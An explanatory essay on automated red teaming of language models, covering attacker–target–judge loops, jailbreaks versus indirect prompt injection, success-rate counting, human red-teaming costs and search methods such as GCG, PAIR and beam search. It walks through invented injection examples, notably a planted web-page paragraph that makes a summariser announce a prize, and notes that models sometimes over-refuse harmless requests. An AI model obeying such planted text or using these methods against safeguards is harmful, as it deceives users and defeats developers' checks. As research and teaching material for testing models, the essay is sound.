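# Automated red teaming as search: how attack prompts are generated, varied and scored

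## What is automated red teaming, and what are its parts?

Automated red teaming is the use of programs, usually language models, to find inputs that make another language model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the failures. A language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large body of text. Developers train the models behind ChatGPT and similar products further, to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Red teaming looks for inputs that get a model to go along with requests it should refuse.

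### What models refuse, and where the training runs out

Developers set the rules. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 120 papers, compares the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI and finds much the same core rules in both, which prohibit illegal use and use that could physically harm the user or anyone else. Some developers also specify how the model itself should behave. OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* (2025) its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), and the document sets out "red-line" principles on human safety and human rights. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on OpenAI's automated red teamer of that name, gives a more concrete list of failures to look for, including forbidden help with self-harm, illicit activity, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

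Developers teach the model these rules by example. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate prewritten replies to bad requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies to malicious prompts, and the training procedure rewards the safe ones. Either way, the model trains on a limited set of prompts and has to generalise to anything else people might type.

Safety training generalises imperfectly, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives two reasons in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The first is mismatched generalisation, which means that the model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covered, so it can understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*. Researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards with prompts in languages that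 have little training text, because its safety training had not included such attacks. The second reason is that the model has competing objectives. It has learned both to refuse harmful requests and to do what users ask, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. Asking the model to play a character can do this, since staying in character is a way of following instructions.

Training a model on known attacks has limited benefit. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of attacks are small and that a model can quickly overfit to them, learning to resist the patterns in the collection while staying vulnerable to others. Developers also cannot simply teach the model to refuse more. Lin and colleagues describe models that refuse harmless questions, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process, because of one alarming word. Such refusals make the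 product worse, so developers want to know fairly precisely where the real failures are.

### From war games to language models

NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the name goes back at least to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to stand in for the Soviet Union in its exercises, and computer security later borrowed it for testers who think like an attacker.

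The term "red teaming" is used more loosely in AI than in the fields it came from. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies on their own models, and found no agreement on what to test, how to organise the testing or what counts as success. On their reading, a 2023 US executive order that used the term eight times left most of those questions open. Testers also differ in purpose, which matters a good deal for automated methods. Some want an example showing that a failure is possible, while others want to measure how often the model fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red teaming was never designed to produce such a measurement.

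For a long time, people wrote attack prompts by hand. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that one language model can write them at scale to attack another, and *AdversaBench* (2026) treats this result as the starting point for automated red teaming.

### The loop

In most automated red teaming systems, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model (the one under test) replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker uses the score to make its next proposal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the target M and the judge R. The target turns a prompt p into a response y, written M(p) → y, and the judge gives that response a score, R(M(p); p). The attacker's task is to find prompts whose responses score high.

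In the same paper, Beutel and colleagues wanted many varied goals, so they asked a language model to write 200 and gave it a couple of samples as a guide. One harmless sample paired the instruction "say you have won a car" with the criterion "mentions winning a car". The instruction specifies what the attacker should aim for. The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question for the judge, roughly "Does this text mention winning a car?" The judge is another language model, and the score is its probability of answering "yes".

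Suppose, then, that a user asks the target to summarise a web page about pruning roses, and that the attacker controls one paragraph of the page. (The scores here are invented.)

1. The attacker's first paragraph is a bare instruction to announce the prize. The target ignores it and summarises the advice on roses. The judge returns 0.01.
2. The attacker receives the reply and the score, and rewrites the paragraph so that it reads more like part of the page. This time the summary remarks in passing that the page carries a notice about a competition. The judge returns 0.3.
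3. The attacker keeps whatever earned the remark and changes the rest. The summary now ends by telling the user that they have won a car. The judge returns 0.97, the program stores the paragraph as a success, and the run stops.

A false report of a car hurts nobody, but it is still a failure because the user asked about roses and got a sentence that a stranger wanted them to read. The system would work the same way with a more harmful goal. The example also shows why judges sometimes err. A summary that correctly warned the user about a fake prize notice would also "mention winning a car", so a judge could mistake it for a successful attack.

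*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives the procedure as a ten-line algorithm. The system runs the current attack and returns it if the judge marks it successful. Otherwise, the system obtains a criticism of the attempt and passes it to the attacker, along with the history of earlier attempts. This repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget of attempts runs out. The feedback in this system is a written diagnosis, while in others it is just a number.

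The parts can vary more than the overall structure. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a fourth role, a goal generator, which supplies G goals per round. The attacker tries each goal K times, making G × K attempts. The scorer may be a language model, a trained classifier or a fixed rule, depending on the target. For instance, a rule is enough to detect that the target has refused a harmless request. The attacker is usually a model without safety training, because a model with the usual guardrails may refuse to red-team, as Beutel and colleagues found.

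Feedback can also change either just the next prompt or the attacker itself. In the first approach, the attacker reads the result of its last attempt and writes a better one, starting afresh with every new goal. In the second, a training procedure adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely. Training takes far more computation at the outset, but the attacker carries what it has learned from one goal to the next.

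### What the attacker can see

How the attacker improves a prompt depends on its access to the target. With white-box access, it has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given reply. It can use these to pick out promising word substitutions before trying them. With black-box access, it sees only the target's replies, so it has to send prompts and learn from what comes back.

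NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical, since they use the interface that ordinary users have, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against a worst-case adversary. The boundary isn't firm, because some prompts transfer between models. An outsider can search with white-box access on a model whose weights are public, then try the resulting prompts on a closed one. NIST calls intermediate cases grey-box. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box with a limited number of queries, but after a query it often receives the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text, which is more than most outside attackers would get.

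### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The rose page is an example of prompt injection, which differs from the better-known jailbreak in who the attacker is. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, intended to get round restrictions on its output, for example by wording a request so that the model supplies forbidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, and the user is often the victim. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's public account of the system, gives the example of an email, web page or code repository containing text designed to make the model upload private data to someone else's server.

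Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same input. Nothing in the form of a web page marks it as something to summarise rather than obey. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a document or a tool's output. As models do more work as agents, reading files and acting on them, they process more text that a stranger might have written.

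In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. If the developer of the rose assistant had told it never to mention prizes, and a user talked it into announcing one, that would be both a direct injection and, by NIST's definition, a jailbreak, since it gets round a restriction on output. The search itself changes little between direct and indirect attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* uses one loop for direct misuse and indirect injection, and varies only where the attack text goes. However, the two differ in which attacks are valid. A realistic injector may control one paragraph of a page but not the user's question or the workings of the search tool, so Wallace and colleagues automatically check each proposed attack and give the attacker no reward for an invalid one.

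### Counting successes

The usual summary of a red-teaming run is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Lin and colleagues define it as the number of test prompts with which the model complied, divided by the total number of test prompts. This definition becomes ambiguous when the attacker gets more than one try.

Suppose an attacker makes twenty attempts on each of ten web pages, and one attempt per page gets the car mentioned. The success rate is 5 per cent if we count attempts (10 out of 200), but 100 per cent if we count goals, where a page is a success if any attempt on it worked. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name "attack success rate" suggests the first count, while published rates usually reflect the second, which depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success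 in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time therefore has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

The definition of success rate can vary even within a single project. The GPT-Red paper defines it as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, whereas OpenAI's public account of the same system reports, for one of its results, the average over all attempts. A success rate therefore means little without its denominator and the number of tries. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that rates also vary between runs, and they suggest averaging over several.

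### Why one failure is not enough

A high success rate can come from a single trick, but a tester usually wants many different ones. This is partly because one working prompt shows that the model can fail but gives little indication of where else it will. Beutel and colleagues compare instructions for hijacking a car with guidance on laundering money. Both are help with crime, but a model that refuses one may well give the other. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, human testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of risk because it was easy to trigger, and they may have left harder kinds entirely untested.

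The other reason is training, in which developers feed successful attacks back to the model so that it learns to resist them. If those attacks are a thousand versions of one trick, the model overfits and mostly learns to resist that trick. OpenAI says a main reason for automation is that human testers produce valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity that training needs. Variety in wording and tactics matters as well as variety in topic. Wallace and colleagues want an attacker that can produce different styles of attack even for the same goal, partly because they could otherwise need many specialised attackers to train against.

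The basic loop does nothing to encourage varied attacks. It stops at the first success or, if the attacker is being trained, rewards whatever scores well. A judge that checks only whether the reply mentions a car will score the hundredth use of the same trick as highly as the first, so encouraging variety requires an addition to the loop.

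## How much creativity and labour does writing attack prompts by hand take?

The usual argument for automated red teaming is that it saves human effort. Lin and colleagues write in their survey that crafting diverse red-teaming prompts takes "considerable creativity" and is tedious to do by hand. They also judge that automated searches are more systematic and scale better, but often produce less diverse attacks than people do. Both claims are plausible, but the survey gives no measurement or citation for either. The closest it comes to evidence is a long catalogue of tricks, from role play to ciphers, some of which people found by trial and error. The catalogue shows that people have collectively had many ideas, but not how long those ideas took or how many people tried and came up with none.

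"Creative" and "tedious" also describe different kinds of work. Someone has to think of a way to attack the model, write enough versions of it to be useful, and read the replies to decide which attempts worked. Much of what they read may be disturbing. A program that does one of these tasks can still leave the others to people, so the evidence for each task needs to be assessed separately.

### The price of 38,961 attacks

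Some of the most detailed figures come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and asked them to get an AI assistant to behave badly in conversation. Workers chose their own topics and briefly described their plan before they began. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, after which the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

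Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so each conversation took at most six minutes. At that pace, all 38,961 attacks took no more than about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

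Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and say that engineering time and the cost of training and running the models raise the total at least tenfold. An attack that cost less than two dollars to write therefore cost more than $15 in total. Automating the attacks would save the crowdworkers' pay, but would still require engineers and running models.

The workers rated about 35 per cent of their conversations as successful attacks, a figure that pools targets of quite different strength. The hardest target was a system that generated sixteen replies to each message and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that it resisted attacks partly because its replies were evasive. The labour needed for one success therefore depends heavily on the target, and all of these targets date from 2022.

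About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. This share counts attempts, so it mostly reflects how many sets each person chose to do. Ganguli and colleagues estimated skill separately, with a statistical model that allowed for which system each worker had faced and how harmful their stated aims were. They found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies.

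### Having the idea

The gaps in the Anthropic dataset are probably its best evidence about creativity. When the researchers attacked their models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the workers' data. One was role play, in which they asked the model to play a malevolent character and it did. Role play has since become one of the best-known jailbreaks. The workers also never tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues think that a group with more domain experts might have tried it.

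This suggests that extra labour doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. But most of the workers earned more by finishing more sets, which gave them a reason not to look for any.

Attacking a weak target takes little creativity. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies over conversations of 14 turns. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset holds 5,784 conversations, with 78,874 messages from both sides. The bot said something offensive at least once in 4,581 conversations (79 per cent). Plain rudeness was often enough, as the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9 per cent of inoffensive ones.

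The 79 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 35 per cent, because these conversations were longer and a single bad reply was enough for one to count. The variation between bots within the dataset is more useful. About 10 per cent of replies were offensive when a classifier screened the bot's output, 29 per cent for the same bot without one, and nearly 90 per cent for a bot set to a hostile style. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots on these figures, because the workers' skill and experience varied over the collection period.

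*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the main source on where ideas for attacks come from. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and asked them to demonstrate an attack on screen. The group included security professionals, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques based on 1,603 minutes of recordings.

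The interviewees said they relied on intuition, built up through a lot of trial and error, and borrowed heavily from others. One estimated that the active community was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who kept picking up and altering each other's ideas. Even a professional red teamer said that their team had gone back to "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". If most attacks are variations on shared ideas, it is hard to say how much creativity any single prompt required.

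Inie and colleagues recruited the people who posted most about jailbreaks, most of whom jailbroke models for fun in their own time. Their study is therefore weak evidence about how hard an ordinary tester would find the work, though it is good evidence about how skilled enthusiasts do it. They also cite a user study by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, which found that people without specific training could jailbreak models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

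So the evidence for the claim about creativity is circumstantial. None of these studies measured time spent thinking separately from time spent typing, and it isn't obvious how to do so.

### Writing variants

The claim about tedium is easier to check. Most of the non-professionals Inie and colleagues interviewed estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally up to a day if they meant to write about it. Anthropic's crowdworkers took far less time, at six minutes per attack. The most likely explanation is that the crowdworkers could choose any topic and move on after a few turns, whereas the non-professionals wanted a particular output and kept going until they got it. Both figures are rough, since the interviewees relied on memory and the crowdworkers worked at the pace of paid piecework.

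People also take shortcuts. Some of Anthropic's workers used a fill-in-the-blank template that asked for an insult for a given target, starting with a given letter. They could produce another attack with almost no thought by changing the target or the letter. Ganguli and colleagues regard this as low-quality data and point to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible. Programs rewarded only for success fail in a similar way. The greater variety that Lin and colleagues credit to manual work therefore depends on who the attackers are and what they are paid for.

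Researchers have also had to take steps to get varied messages from human writers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), a forerunner of the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue work, people tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label as acceptable. To vary the messages, the interface gave them a topic half the time, drawn from a list of 1,365 that included commuting and Gouda cheese. The researchers also awarded points, which had no effect on pay, to make the task feel like a game.

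One red teamer in the interview study worked more methodically, using a spreadsheet. The rows listed 10 or 20 ways of attacking, and the columns listed sensitive attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. The red teamer wanted to test every combination to see whether the model failed more often on some attributes than on others. Manual work can therefore be systematic, but 20 approaches and 10 attributes already make 200 prompts, and one would want a program to fill in a grid of that size.

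Developers keep updating their models, and Inie and colleagues found that an attack that works one day may fail the next. Most of their interviewees had no structured way to record their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should have one. Some of the labour presumably went into rediscovering what somebody had already tried.

### Judging the replies

Anyone can tell whether a model has told a user that they have won a car. Most real goals are harder to judge, but researchers have at least measured how reliably people judge them. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks, half against each of two models. They then measured how well these three ratings and the attacker's own agreed, using Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

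| Who rated, and how | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) |
|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers, five-point scale | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers, success or failure only | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers without the attacker, success or failure only | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. Xu and colleagues got similar results when at least three people labelled the type of offence in each message. On a comparable scale, agreement was 0.41 for the type and 0.53 for the simpler question of whether a message was offensive.

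With agreement this low, one reader's verdict is weak evidence, but using more readers adds a lot of work. Checking 1,000 attacks took 3,000 readings, and checking the whole Anthropic dataset the same way would have taken about 117,000. The 35 per cent success rate is based on a single reading of each attack, by the person who had the most interest in calling it a success.

Some replies also need an expert to judge them. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could tell dangerous chemistry instructions from plausible nonsense. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, expect this problem to grow, because judging the risk in a model's replies takes more knowledge as the model becomes more capable. They run such tests themselves, and although they don't quantify this forecast, it is hard to see how it could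 be wrong.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Before starting, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had worked on the safety of technology company workers exposed to harmful content. On their advice, they warned the attackers about what they might see, told them to stay within topics they could tolerate, and encouraged breaks. They considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking, because reviewers have to read conversations that other people chose to have.

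They therefore used a smaller group for the reviewing, from the freelance platform Upwork, with whom they had a closer relationship. They paid this group by the hour, at least $20, so that nobody had a quota to meet, and kept in daily contact through a shared chat channel. Reviewers could preview a conversation and choose to skip it.

The researchers then asked the reviewers how the work had made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the tasks. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people who worked under unusually careful conditions, and they can't show effects that appear months later. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological harm and reduced productivity among the risks of red teaming,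 particularly for people from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but don't estimate how common the harm is.

### Paying for human testers today

Recent programmes mostly seek expertise and ideas rather than a large volume of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI picks outside testers to suit the product. It prioritised areas such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers see. Testing an early version, before safety measures are added, reveals the underlying risks, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testers record each prompt and reply in a set format, usually with a risk rating and their reasons. Staff must then judge whether the reply breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

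OpenAI also uses models for the tedious work of varying testers' prompts and checking the results. For DALL-E 3, it used the testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system had refused or adequately rewritten each request. Ahmad and colleagues say that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, though they don't say how much.

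In July 2026 Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the company has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is separately building a network of specialists who can join its red teaming directly. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size. If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000. These are unrestricted research gifts, so the amounts don't measure the cost of finding an attack.

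Microsoft argues that finding many of the most serious failures takes knowledge of a language, region or technical field that no single internal team has. Microsoft has an interest in promoting its own programme, but the argument fits the gap in Anthropic's data, where a crowd of generalists never thought to ask for code.

Public contests pay for results instead. HackAPrompt, an early example, collected many attacks across ten levels of difficulty, but the goal was nearly always to make the model print one fixed sentence. A contest can therefore collect many prompts while exploring very few kinds of failure. Inie and colleagues suggest that the shared goal may also have influenced the strategies people used.

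The security company Gray Swan has run a contest platform called the Arena since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it reopened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first contest broke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes. He said models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. These times are one executive's recollections, and they don't give a success rate because they leave out the people who tried and failed.

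The new contest is about indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Fredrikson says setting up such attacks takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but only because Gray Swan has worked hard to keep it engaged.

Yet Fredrikson also thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The two views are compatible if a knack for misleading models is still fairly common but building a realistic setting in which to use it now takes more work.

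## How can prompt generation be described as a search?

A program that generates attack prompts needs a set of candidate prompts, a way to recognise a good one, and a way to get from one candidate to another. Lin and colleagues compare methods by how they make these three choices. They call such a program a "searcher" and explain it by analogy with depth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. Depth-first search follows one chain of links as far as it goes, then backs up to the last node with an untried link and continues from there. It stops when it reaches a node with the required property.

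The state space is the set of all candidates, such as every node in a graph. In red teaming, it contains every possible prompt or every possible suffix (a string added to the end of a request). The search goal is the condition to reach or the score to raise. The search operation produces new candidates from the current ones, for example by following a link, swapping a word or asking a language model for a rewrite.

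### Sorting methods by their parts

Some prompt searchers start from templates, which are known jailbreaks with a gap for the request. They combine or alter templates, fill the gap, discard the prompts that fail and often add the successful ones to their library. Other prompt searchers start from the bare request and gradually make it harder to recognise. Suffix searchers leave the request unchanged and look for a string to append that will work on many requests.

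A search has a direct goal if a judge decides whether the target's reply is the unwanted one. It has a proxy goal if it aims for something easier that is expected to accompany success. Lin and colleagues describe two common proxies. One is indirect wording, which hides the request's purpose. The other is a reply that opens with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here is", on the theory that a model that starts to comply will continue.

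They divide operations into continuous ones, which they associate with gradients, and discrete ones, which edit the text directly. The continuous group includes reinforcement learning and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG swaps one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The discrete group includes joining templates, genetic algorithms (which combine and mutate successful prompts) and rewriting by a language model.

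Lin and colleagues' table sorts 20 methods this way. Sixteen search over prompts, half of them with templates, and four search over suffixes. Of the sixteen, six have direct goals and ten have proxies. These five rows show the range:

| Method | State space | Search goal | Search operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Prompts, no templates | Direct: a language model judges the reply | A language model rewrites the prompt |
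| EEE | Prompts, no templates | Direct: a trained classifier judges the reply | Reinforcement learning |
| FuzzLLM | Prompts, with templates | Proxy: indirect wording | Joining templates, then rewriting |
| JADE | Prompts, no templates | Proxy: indirect wording | Changes to the sentence's grammar |
| AutoDAN-I | Suffixes | Proxy: an agreeing first phrase, plus readability | GCG |

Changing one part of the search gives a new method. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping AutoDAN-I's token swaps but aiming for a different proxy, such as a reply in cipher. They don't test this, but *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) tests similar changes. It keeps GCG's token swaps but replaces the standard agreeing phrase with opening phrases chosen to suit each target. On the open model Llama 3, the share of requests that got a complete, on-topic answer rose from 16 to 70 per cent. It rose to 80 per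 cent when the state space was also changed, so that the search wrote the whole prompt instead of just the suffix.

### One goal, two searchers

The loop that planted a prize notice in a page about roses was a prompt searcher with a direct goal, no templates and rewriting by a language model. Here are two quite different searchers for the direct injection, in which a user tries to make the rose assistant announce that they have won a car, despite its developer's ban on mentioning prizes. (The scores are again invented.)

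The first works like GCG, with white-box access. Its states are 20-token suffixes placed after the plain request to announce the prize. Its proxy goal is a reply that starts "Sure, here is your prize announcement". The score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant starts its reply this way, so lower is better.

1. The suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks. The agreeing phrase has a probability of 0.001, which is a loss of 6.9.
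2. The program uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries several hundred single swaps and keeps the best. The probability rises to 0.002, a loss of 6.2.
3. After several hundred rounds, the suffix is a string of unrelated word fragments. The probability is 0.6 and the loss 0.5.

The assistant now replies, "Here is the prize announcement. There are no prizes. The roses should flower in June." The search has nearly met its proxy goal, but the reply is no use to the tester. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. With a GCG suffix, Google's Gemma model had a more than 60 per cent chance of starting its reply with the agreeing phrase, but it completed the reply harmlessly.

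The other searcher needs only the assistant's replies. Each state pairs one of six strategies, such as role play, with one of six formats, such as a letter, and a template turns the pair into a prompt. The operation changes either the strategy or the format. A judge tests the goal directly by checking whether the reply mentions winning a car.

1. Role play in the form of a letter scores 0.02.
2. The program keeps the role play and tries a quiz. The score is 0.4.
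3. It keeps the quiz and replaces the role play with a translation exercise. The score is 0.95, and the search stops.

### How large is the space?

A suffix of N tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has V^N possible values, so a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000^20, or about 10^90. Choosing one of six strategies and one of six formats gives 36 possible pairs.

A program can try all 36 candidates without a clever search. The suffix space is much larger. Each suffix has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token (20 positions times 31,999 alternatives). In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used gradients to shortlist 256 replacements per position, which leaves 5,120 neighbours, and tested 512 of these at each step. A run of 500 steps therefore tests 256,000 suffixes. This is a tiny fraction of the space, so the method depends on a score that changes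 slightly with each swap and shows which swaps bring the suffix closer to working.

The small space contains only what its designer put in, so the search can't find a seventh strategy. The large space presumably contains a great many working suffixes, but nearly everything in it is gibberish.

A rule about which tokens may come next can shrink the search space without listing every allowed sequence. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models (2025)* allows a token only if a language model gives it a probability above 1/τ, given the text so far. Since the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than τ tokens can qualify at each position. If τ is 100, there are at most 100^20, or 10^40, sequences of twenty tokens. That is still far too many to try, but the remaining sequences read more like natural language.

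The number of states is also a poor measure of variety. Millions of suffixes may all exploit one weakness, while the 36 pairs are defined so that any two differ in strategy or format.

### Direct and proxy goals

A proxy such as the agreeing phrase takes little compute to score, because the program can calculate the phrase's probability without generating a reply or running a judge. Zou and colleagues also chose it because many different replies would count as success, so aiming for one exact text would be too strict, and because a shared opening makes it easier to find one suffix for many requests. They included the request itself in the target phrase because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" alone more likely.

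Even with this precaution, the link between the proxy and success can be weak. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labelled every reply by hand. Roughly 90 per cent failed. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or off-topic replies, such as sarcastic ones. The failure rate stayed above 80 per cent. The researchers then inserted the agreeing phrase at the start of the reply, which meets the proxy goal perfectly, and most of the same failures remained. This is strong evidence that the link is weak, because it rules out the possibility that the attacks failed only because GCG hadn't searched hard enough.

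*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the Vicuna model. Attacks with a high loss usually failed, but those with a low loss included both successes and failures. That analysis identified successes by matching keywords, which is cruder than reading the replies. Lin and colleagues say that the connection between indirect wording and success varies considerably between models, but they don't quantify it.

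Direct goals have their own drawbacks. Lin and colleagues note that classifiers inherit biases from their training data, so a search may neglect attacks that the judge scores too low, or exploit the judge's mistakes. Larger judges are generally more accurate but slower, so the same budget allows fewer steps. Geisler and colleagues also found that their judge nearly always returned a score close to 0 or 1. When a search has found only zeros, the scores give no guidance on what to try next. They eased this problem by also scoring partial replies, and by keeping the agreeing phrase as one of the replies that the search tried to make more likely.

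Their experiment is a fairly clean test of changing the objective. They kept GCG's suffixes and token swaps but replaced the probability of one phrase with an estimate of how likely the model was to give any harmful reply. On 200 test requests, the success rate rose from 35 to 73 per cent for Llama 3 and from 32 to 56 per cent for Llama 2.

However, the same judge both guided this search and counted its successes. A search can learn to exploit its judge's errors, and Zhu and colleagues found that existing judges, including this one, overestimate success on newer models. In the worst case, they reported a success rate of nearly 40 per cent where human labels gave 10. Geisler and colleagues also tried their goal with a second search method, using one judge to guide the search and another to count successes. The success rate still rose, from 57 to 69 per cent on Llama 3 and from 17 to 22 per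 cent on Llama 2. So the direct goal probably helps, but the doubling on Llama 3 may overstate how much.

### Gaps in the framework

The division between continuous and discrete operations is confusing. GCG's state is always a string of actual tokens, and the gradient only helps to choose which swaps to test. Zou and colleagues call it discrete optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the attacker also writes ordinary tokens, while its weights change continuously. The second search method that Geisler and colleagues used, projected gradient descent, is more accurately called continuous. It lets each position hold a blend of many tokens, shifts the blend a little along the gradient, and then converts it back to real tokens.

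A more useful distinction would be which model's gradients a method needs. GCG and projected gradient descent need the target's, while reinforcement learning needs only the attacker's, so it works with black-box access to the target.

The framework also has no separate element for the order of the search. *A*-Decoding* (2025), a paper on generating text, uses the standard definition of a search problem, which has five elements: the states, the available actions, the state that each action leads to, the starting state and the goal states. Lin and colleagues' "operation" combines the actions and their results, and they leave out the starting state, although using a template is largely a decision about where to start. Neither scheme specifies which candidate to work on next. Depth-first and breadth-first search differ only in this choice, with breadth-first search visiting all the nearest nodes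 before moving further out.

PAIR and a method called TAP have identical entries in Lin and colleagues' table, even though PAIR refines its attempts one after another and TAP builds a tree of alternatives and prunes the weak ones.

Recent experiments suggest that the search order matters a lot. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) studies audits in which one model holds a long conversation with another to draw out bad behaviour. The state is the conversation so far, and the operation adds a message. The usual tool, Petri, follows one conversation and rolls back when it stops making progress, which is nearly depth-first search. The paper compares this with beam search, which kept four conversations going, tried two new messages in each, and kept four of the eight results.

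They measured the highest score that a judge gave at any point in an audit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the program chose the four survivors at random, beam search beat Petri by an average of 0.24 on the smallest target and 0.15 on the two larger ones, with the same token budget. Choosing the survivors by an estimate of how promising they were generally added less than 0.1. Measuring only the highest score favours trying many branches, but it suits a tester who wants one clear example of a failure.

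Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to GCG in *Breadth Beats Depth*. They split the usual 500 steps between ten separate runs of 30 steps and 50-step continuations of four of the resulting suffixes. Success on Llama 2, the model they searched against, rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing suffixes, which gave extra weight to the requests that were hardest to get through. Success was 55 per cent when they used the rule only to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65.2 per cent when they used it only for the final choice.

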